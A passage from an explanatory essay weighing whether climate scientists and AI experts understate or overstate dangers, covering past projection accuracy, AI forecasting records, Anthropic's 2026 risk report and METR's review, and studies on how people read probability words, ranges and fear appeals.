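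Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove scientists were holding back. When a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing, he couldn't name one on the spot. He took the silence as a sign of reticence, but disagreement with him would also explain it. Only evidence of glaciologists' private opinions, such as an anonymous survey, could show which explanation was right.

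Fear of attack can also affect the words scientists choose. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that scientists began to write about a "pause" in global warming in response to contrarians, although the evidence did not show one. But Brysse and colleagues doubt that attacks explain the whole pattern, because the attacks were concentrated in the United States, while the IPCC's authors come from all over the world.

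Hansen's own forecast illustrates the opposite danger. He supposed that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount added would double each decade. By 2095 the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256, or 511 centimetres. If the amount doubled every 20 years instead, the total would be only about 52 centimetres. Hansen said he could not prove that ten years was the right doubling time, yet he considered it nearly certain that continued growth in emissions would raise the sea by several metres within about a century. In 2021, with 14 more years of evidence, the IPCC said only that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100.

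*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Oppenheimer, Oreskes, Brysse, O'Reilly and three others, examines how scientific assessments work, focusing mainly on consensus drafting. In the Scientific American article *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, quoted in Gray (2019), they describe three pressures: scientists want to speak with one voice, believe that conservative conclusions will protect them, and hesitate to give any estimate when the data conflict. These pressures can produce "least common denominator" results, so the book recommends that assessments stop treating consensus as the goal.

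The article opens with a weaker example, a correction by Britain's Met Office which suggested that the oceans had warmed by about 0.1°C more than scientists had thought. The error came from old ways of measuring water temperature, such as hauling up water in canvas bags, so it is weak evidence about whether scientists were reluctant to report the warming.

A drive for consensus can explain why the errors understate the danger only if the panel also finds alarming outliers harder to accept than reassuring ones. Otherwise, a panel that publishes only what everyone accepts should drop its most optimistic members' views along with its most pessimistic ones, and its range would be too narrow at both ends.

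### Schmidt's objection and Rahmstorf's reply

Schmidt thinks climate scientists trust quantitative arguments more than qualitative ones, and that this is a simpler and better explanation for why the ice was left out than a dislike of drama. He also suspects that the thesis is too hard to refute, because nobody expects reticent scientists to admit their reticence.

He points out that scientists do make dramatic predictions when they think they have the numbers to support them. A few predicted, only by extending a curve, that the Arctic's summer ice would soon disappear. Another group forecast in 2008 that the world was about to cool. Schmidt and others criticised such claims for their weak physics. A dramatic claim about collapsing ice cliffs came from a quantitative model, and scientists later moderated it because of better statistics.

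Rahmstorf replied in a comment under the article that he agreed with most of it but thought the scientists who made dramatic predictions were rare exceptions. He wrote that people who have lived all their lives in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, and that a scientist who speaks out risks ridicule from colleagues and attacks in public. He also thought consensus writing would tend to remove even plausible worst cases.

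*Sealevelgate* (Rahmstorf 2010) used a thought experiment to show how differently people treat overstating a danger and understating it. It imagined that the IPCC had predicted up to 3 metres of sea-level rise by assuming more warming than in its own highest temperature scenario, extending the calculation to 2105 instead of 2100, and using models that greatly overestimated past sea-level rise. Sceptics would have called it a scandal. These invented faults reverse choices the IPCC actually made in 2007. Its range, for instance, ended in the 2090s and came from models that had underestimated the past rise.

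The thought experiment is persuasive about how the public would have reacted, but it doesn't show why the authors made those choices. They may have feared such a scandal, or they may have just used the best models they had. Urs Neu, another reader of Schmidt's article, thought that scientists are very cautious about processes they can't simulate, and that leaving these out can make the worst case look milder than it is. His view fits both men's evidence.

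Schmidt and his opponents also agree on an older example, the Antarctic ozone hole. Before 1985, scientists knew in theory about the chemical reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica, but almost none of their models included them, so the hole took them by surprise. When NASA's scientists took those reactions seriously in 1992, they raised the alarm about ozone over the Arctic.

### How the old projections turned out

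If scientists generally prefer milder conclusions, their old temperature projections should have been too low. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, four had predicted too much warming, and three had predicted too little.

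A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the change in "forcing", the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. They calculated

implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

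where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, but the world warmed by only 0.6°C because the forcing rose by only 1 watt. The projection was 50% too high, but both ratios give about 2.2°C, so the model described the climate correctly.

By this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations. Two of the remaining three overstated the climate's sensitivity, and one understated it. The test also shows that the First Assessment Report predicted too much warming because its projection assumed forcing would grow 55% faster than it did. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because he overestimated future levels of methane and industrial gases such as CFCs.

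Some of the earliest models got the temperature right partly by luck. They left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made their projections too high, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too low. The two errors roughly cancelled out. This fits Schmidt's explanation that a missing process can cause an error in either direction.

Schmidt co-wrote this evaluation, but anyone can check the comparison, since the group published its data and code. More seriously, the evaluation covers only average temperature, which climate models predict best. It also tests central projections, so it can't show whether scientists gave too little weight to the worst-case tail.

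A 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and others, described in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, checked the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 1996 report. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. That error is much smaller than the one Brysse and colleagues found for the 2001 report, which they checked over a shorter and earlier period.

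But the error in the total was smaller than the error for the ice sheets. The 1996 assessment underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other causes of sea-level rise, which researchers could model well, by more than 1 centimetre. Researchers could not yet model the processes behind the ice-sheet error. They knew little about how warm ocean water can melt Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected.

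The more recent *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, 2026) is more reassuring. It tested the IPCC's regional projections after filtering out most of the natural fluctuations. The observations fell within the projections' 90% ranges across 96% of the ocean's area, so the ranges were, if anything, a little too wide. This evidence is weaker than the 96% figure suggests, because neighbouring parts of the ocean rise and fall together. The projections also tended to overestimate the effect of water added by melting ice, the opposite of the error in 1996, so assessments have not consistently underestimated ice loss.

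### Which version of the thesis survives

Climate scientists' temperature projections have mostly been accurate, and their errors have gone in both directions, so it is wrong to say that they understate every aspect of the danger. Science Feedback, a website where scientists check claims in the media, reviewed a newspaper article that accused climate scientists of drastically underestimating the pace of climate change. Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher, answered that their predictions had been broadly accurate since at least 1990.

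Assessments have understated the danger in a narrower set of cases, when their main numbers left out a poorly understood process that would mostly have made things worse. This was true of ice sheets in 2007 and of permafrost carbon for years. Oreskes still thinks the problem may affect projections for the Arctic. In *Downplaying the Pace of Arctic Warming*, she warns that low estimates can make people believe they have more time than they do.

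The evidence about motives is weaker. Harris and Hansen make it plausible that fear of attack or a dislike of drama influenced some scientists. But a preference for effects that models can calculate explains both why ice and permafrost effects were left out and why the temperature projections were not also too low. The main thing it doesn't explain is why the 2007 report did not describe its range as a lower bound.

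A minister who wants to correct for this bias shouldn't increase every official figure by the same proportion. Adding 50% to each would have made most of the temperature projections less accurate and raised the 1996 sea-level projection from 8 centimetres to 12, when the actual rise was 9. It would also have raised the 2007 maximum for sea-level rise from 0.59 to about 0.89 metres, still below the top of the IPCC's likely range in 2021. She should instead ask the authors which processes they left out, and whether including them would be more likely to raise or lower the figure.

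## Whether AI experts understate or overstate the danger

Some of AI experts' dated forecasts can now be checked. Large panels of experts and superforecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, which partly matches the pattern of understatement in climate science. But some of the best-known forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, and AI experts face pressures to exaggerate that were much weaker for climate scientists.

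### Forecasts that were too slow

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of human extinction and also answered questions about the next few years. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four results in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
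|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who didn't foresee that would probably get all four wrong, and it is fairer to count them as one big surprise.

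The participants expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on the climate questions. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a habit of expecting fast change that happened to be right in this case.

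The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

AI Impacts' surveys also suggest that researchers underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. The 13-year shift means that something had surprised the researchers, but it doesn't show that 2047 is right.

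A standing panel should provide a better record. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy to answer questions roughly once a month. Most of the panel's forecasts are too recent to score, but AI has already reached the FrontierMath level that the experts forecast in the International AI Safety Report 2026, about four years early.

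### Forecasts that were too fast

People have predicted runaway technological progress for more than a century. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

The best-known recent example is AI 2027, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

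In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project compared the story with events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, a development predicted for one year after publication would take 16 months, which is a much smaller error than the tournament's. The group correctly predicted a surge in automated coding in early 2026. It also expected the best Chinese models to be about six months behind the best American ones, and the actual gap was about seven. But the Chinese government does not seem to have merged its companies' AI projects, as it does in the story, and the leading American companies' security is worse than the story predicted. The group's biggest error was expecting public interest in AI to grow, when the survey it was using showed no growth.

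These are the group's own grades. It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the 70% to 90% is not directly comparable with its April figure of about 65%.

The group's members have also moved their dates in both directions. When AI 2027 came out, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031. Lifland moved it to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 in November, largely because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. *The Guardian* then ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors.

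One source of confusion was that 2027 had never been Lifland's central estimate. At publication, Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. Many readers mistook the plausible fast path in AI 2027 for the most likely one, as climate scientists had done with RCP8.5.

Within months of those headlines, the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that new models had improved at coding faster than they had expected.

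Such dates depend on numbers that are hard to measure. One of the group's methods starts with how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times for mid-2026, a gain of 1 over unaided work. If the gain doubles every five months and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19, then the gain must double about 4.2 more times (log₂ 19), which takes about 21 months. The same calculation gives about 44 months if it starts from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present speed-up, 1.04 times, which is a gain of 0.04.

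### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. It therefore matters whether the speed-up is just under or just over twofold.

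In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets reported this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

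METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. In effect, the public report understated the acceleration by leaving out how close it was to the threshold. Oppenheimer and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the IPCC's 2007 summaries, which dropped caveats found in the full chapters.

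METR also studied the acceleration itself. By Brinsa's account, most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. An index of test results gave 1.9 times, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were. "Less than two" may therefore have been true. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

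A company has an obvious motive to stay below its own threshold, but people without that motive underestimated the acceleration by more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The understatement may therefore have been partly an ordinary forecasting error. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

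METR's finding also makes AI 2027 a weaker example of a forecast that predicted progress too early. Mowshowitz says the acceleration is several months ahead of the story's schedule, and Cotra thinks a simple reading of the evidence implies earlier dates than the AI 2027 authors have been projecting.

### Whether the climate explanations apply

The preference for measurable things is the explanation for climate scientists' least-drama bias that fits AI best. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. As with the ice sheets in 2007, including what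 was left out could only have made the picture more worrying.

Better tests might have helped, but by the summer Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to a blog post on the later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models score near the top of a test, it can't measure how much further they have improved.

Relying on measurements can also exaggerate progress. METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and AI may be improving more slowly at deciding which experiment to run next. But an earlier METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Measurements can therefore err in either direction, as climate models did when they left out a process.

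There is less evidence that fear of ridicule keeps AI experts quiet. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often treat talk of human-level AI as a fantasy or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies take it entirely seriously. That would give a nervous expert a reason to say less. It also fits Soares's story of the dinner guests who would mention only Iran to an elected official. But many eminent researchers signed a public statement in May 2023 warning of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini recount that the UN Secretary-General responded with a call for action less than two weeks later. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

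AI researchers also have anonymous surveys on the disputed question, which Hansen lacked when he accused glaciologists of holding back. A good test would ask the same experts for their estimates twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. Consistently lower published figures would be direct evidence of reticence.

Consensus drafting affects the official reports, as Maria Ressa implied when she called the UN panel's findings the floor of its members' concern. It has little effect on the rest of the field, where many of the most influential warnings come from individuals and small teams. The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish separate dates, and METR told readers that its team was not unanimous. A minister who reads only the official reports will probably get a milder picture than one who also reads the forecasters.

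Critics attack AI experts from both sides, whereas climate scientists mainly faced accusations of exaggerating. Marc Andreessen, an AI investor, has divided AI pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, have argued that the optimists are promoting a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. An AI expert therefore can't escape criticism just by sounding calmer, though one who wants to keep Andreessen as an investor might still have a financial reason to do so.

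### Pressures towards drama

Many people choose to work on AI safety because they are already worried about AI. The 2022 tournament's experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. This is good evidence that worried people were overrepresented among the experts, but not that worry impaired their judgement, since they did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions.

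Temperament may matter too. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mostly in disposition, and put his own concern down to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini similarly argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical knowledge. If they are right, when an expert sounds alarmed or calm, the minister is learning something about the expert as well as about AI.

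AI companies can also use alarming claims as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, under its own more precise definition. A prediction like Anthropic's could help a company attract investors and staff. But Anthropic could also have advertised in August by announcing that AI was roughly doubling the speed of its research, a claim its private figures would have supported. Commercial interests seem to encourage dramatic claims in some documents and discourage them in others.

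The company's staff may exaggerate more freely. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considered this very loose evidence. The AI Futures Project suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate such gains. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 times, half what an internal survey had found in April.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks the staff may be about right. AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better software. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while computing power grows as before, software must improve three times as fast. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour,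 so tripling it requires nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. On this account, staff could be 12 times faster at their desks while the company progresses only twice as fast. The estimate depends on labour and computing power mattering equally, and if researchers often have to wait for computers, they would need an even larger gain.

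The claim that funders reward urgency has the least evidence. Critics of AI Impacts pointed to its funding from effective altruists, but that doesn't show the funding changed its survey results. Grant records could provide a better test by showing whether applicants with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates were more likely to get funding. AI 2027 is a small counterexample. Its near date had made its authors famous, yet Lifland pushed back the expected arrival of expert-level AI by four years in the seven months after publication.

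### Predicting capability and predicting catastrophe

Almost everything in this record concerns what AI can do and how soon. An expert who wants to estimate the danger also has to judge what would happen next. If only AI that outperforms people at most work could cause a catastrophe, then

p(catastrophe by 2100) = p(such AI by 2100) × p(catastrophe, given such AI).

Suppose an expert in 2022 put the first factor at 40% and the second at 10%, for a combined estimate of 4%. After several years of rapid progress, she raises the first factor to 90%. Her new combined estimate depends on what she has learned about controlling AI in the meantime.

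| What she has learned about control | Second factor | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9% |
| It is easier than she thought | 3% | 2.7% |
| It is harder than she thought | 20% | 18% |

She underestimated AI progress in all three cases, but in one of them she now thinks her original 4% was too high.

Many experts think faster progress brings more danger, partly because it leaves less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated a much higher risk if progress is rapid than if it is slow. But this is also a forecast, so it can't confirm that experts have underestimated the risk. The median risk estimate among AI Impacts' respondents stayed the same even as their forecast dates moved earlier.

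The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them about things other than AI, so a modest relationship could still emerge when more resolve in 2030. One of those is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Even if Bostrom does affirm it, that won't settle whether such AI is likely to kill anyone.

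A reviewer can fault a company's account of its progress and still agree with its risk assessment. METR thought Anthropic had probably said too little about how fast its research was accelerating, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

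## How people respond to ranges, small probabilities and alarming messages

Even if the researcher knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe, she would still have to give the minister roughly the right idea of it. Each of the four positions relies on a claim about listeners: that they mistake a worst case for a prediction, ignore anything called "unlikely", stop trusting experts who admit doubt, or respect a blunt warning. Psychologists have tested versions of these claims, mostly on members of the public and mostly on the topics of climate change, official statistics or vaccines.

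### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only verbal probability terms, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

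| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | At least 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | No more than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | No more than 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". About half of the words-only group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, but they did only slightly better than the rest of that group.

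Some of the sentences were hard to follow. One called it very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative the experimenters created to balance the number of positive and negative terms. But readers gave similar answers to easier sentences with the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the result.

A later survey by Budescu and others collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), presented at an IPCC meeting, reports that people in all 25 samples read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

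These mistakes make firm findings sound less certain and remote dangers sound more probable. A minister who hears that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may take that to mean a one-in-three chance, when the researcher meant less than one in ten.

Budescu also proposed redefining the IPCC's terms to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new definitions from the answers of American respondents. About 40% of British and Australian readings fitted these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readings still did not fit, so using numbers looks like the better remedy.

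Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. They may have considered even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. AI experts could easily use "likely" in the same way for a risk of extinction.

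### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

Even when people overestimate the probability behind "very unlikely", they can still think mainly about why the event won't happen. This could explain Rowan Sutton's complaint that policymakers treat the phrase as a cue to ignore the outcome.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 British residents read either that an event was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. The "unlikely" group gave a slightly higher average probability, 24% compared with 19%. Yet when they had to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 97% of them chose a reason why it would not happen, such as the distance to the river, compared with 20% of the "small possibility" group.

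In a further experiment, 802 people each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The wording also changed these estimates.

| What the IPCC was said to have projected | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
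| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |
| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |

The second row matters to people who want experts to lead with the most likely outcome, because "AI will probably not cause a catastrophe" has the same form and readers may take it as one side of an argument. A sentence without the "not" might work better. In another of the experiments, readers expected more scientists to agree that warming was likely to stay below 2°C than that it was unlikely to exceed 2°C, although the two claims are equivalent.

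Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases like "a small probability" because "unlikely" makes climate scientists sound more divided than they are. AI experts are divided, so a minister who hears that there is "a small probability" of catastrophe may wrongly assume that most of them agree it is small. A researcher can avoid both mistakes by giving a number and saying how much other experts disagree with it.

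There is mixed evidence that wording affects how worried people are. Average concern was about the same for all four versions in the table, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". In that experiment, wording had little effect on perceived agreement when the projected warming was higher than people expected. Extinction is probably more extreme than most people expect from AI, so wording may have less effect on perceived agreement about that risk.

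Word choice can affect behaviour too. Juanchich and two colleagues had earlier used a computer game in which players decided whether to leave an area at risk of a landslide. Players were less likely to evacuate when the game called the landslide "unlikely" than when it said there was "a small probability" of one.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts who give a range admit that they don't know the exact answer, and many scientists fear that this makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some with a statement that it "could be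 somewhat higher or lower".

Psychologists often measure such effects in standard deviations, written *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their experiments and got these results.

| What accompanied the figure | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

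The comparison is a little unfair because the sentence contained less information than the range. "Somewhat higher" could mean 1% or 30%. But experts often hedge this vaguely, and the result suggests that doing so reduces trust in them more than giving a range would.

One of the experiments used an article about a fall in unemployment, estimated at 116,000 with a very wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the figure didn't fall significantly when readers saw both the estimate and the range, but it fell by about 0.35 standard deviations when they saw only the range. If the same holds for AI, a researcher who answers "between 1% and 90%" should add a central estimate.

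Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the live BBC News website. Some readers of an article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range did not affect trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

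All these figures describe the present, and statisticians could in principle measure them better. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested a forecast, which is closer to the AI case. The researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,174 American adults to read different versions of a prediction about sea-level rise over the next century. One version gave only the most likely rise, about 4 feet. Another added a worst case, and a third gave both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet.

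*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the share of people with high trust in the scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both extremes of predicted sea-level rise than among those who read only the most likely figure. Howe and colleagues did not find this gain in trust when they added only the worst case. Howe writes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that the full range also led people to see sea-level rise as a more serious problem.

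Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the researcher's choice, and its results favour giving the whole range. It is only mild evidence against leading with the worst case, because even the worst-case group read the most likely figure first, and nobody read about 7 feet alone.

The same experiment also suggests that AI experts could lose trust by stressing uncertainty they can't quantify. Half of the participants read an extra statement that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This cancelled the benefit of the range, and high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the most likely figure. Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

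An AI expert can't honestly follow that advice, because most of what she has to report is uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If she says that estimates run from below 1% to above 90% and that no method exists to choose between them, she is making both the statement that raised trust and the one that lowered it. She will probably lose some trust, but a 4.9-point fall is too small to be a good reason for leaving out the second statement.

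People may also misuse a range. A review of research on risk, *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization*, cites studies in which a range made a risk seem greater than a single estimate did, and in which people considered the upper limit the most reliable figure. Other studies had mixed results. People also tended to blame uncertainty on experts' self-interest or incompetence. A minister who reacts in these ways to the spread of AI estimates will remember the 90% estimate and suspect the experts' motives. This is another reason to show how many experts hold each view.

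### What fear changes

Gavin Schmidt doubted that climate scientists knew how people react to alarming statements. Psychologists have studied fear for decades and can answer part of that question.

*There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015) summarises the largest review of frightening messages, in which Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined 127 research articles covering over 27,000 people in experiments from 1962 to 2014. The messages were generally effective, especially when they recommended doing something once instead of repeatedly. This counts against the common claim that fear simply paralyses people.

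Albarracín qualified these findings in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). Many of the experiments compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, so they didn't necessarily compare frightened people with calm ones. She also advised against relying on fear alone, because teaching people how to change their behaviour is likely to work better in most situations.

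People who hear a health campaign can get vaccinated in an afternoon, but most people who hear a warning about AI have nothing comparable to do. Ministers can take one-off actions, such as funding a research programme or signing an order, so fear might affect their behaviour more than the public's, though this would need to be tested.

Researchers have measured what people think after a frightening message far more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a frightening appeal and found no difference in vaccination rates.

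A climate experiment found the same gap between attitudes and action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes how researchers tested 11 messages and exercises, all proposed by experts, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a literary passage. To measure action, the researchers let participants volunteer for a tedious number-checking task that led to trees being planted, according to a related analysis, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*.

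| What the researchers measured | Most effective approach | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and its dangers | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort spent on planting trees | None | None |

Several of the approaches even reduced the effort people put into planting trees. The effects on the other measures were mostly limited to people who weren't already sceptical about climate change.

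The largest effect by far was that negative emotion made people more willing to share. This may help explain how an Anthropic employee's resignation post drew over 110 million views. It also means that views are a bad measure of whether a warning worked. A researcher who judges her warnings by how far they spread will learn to make them more upsetting, whether or not that changes anyone's mind or leads anyone to support a policy.

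### Experiments with messages about AI

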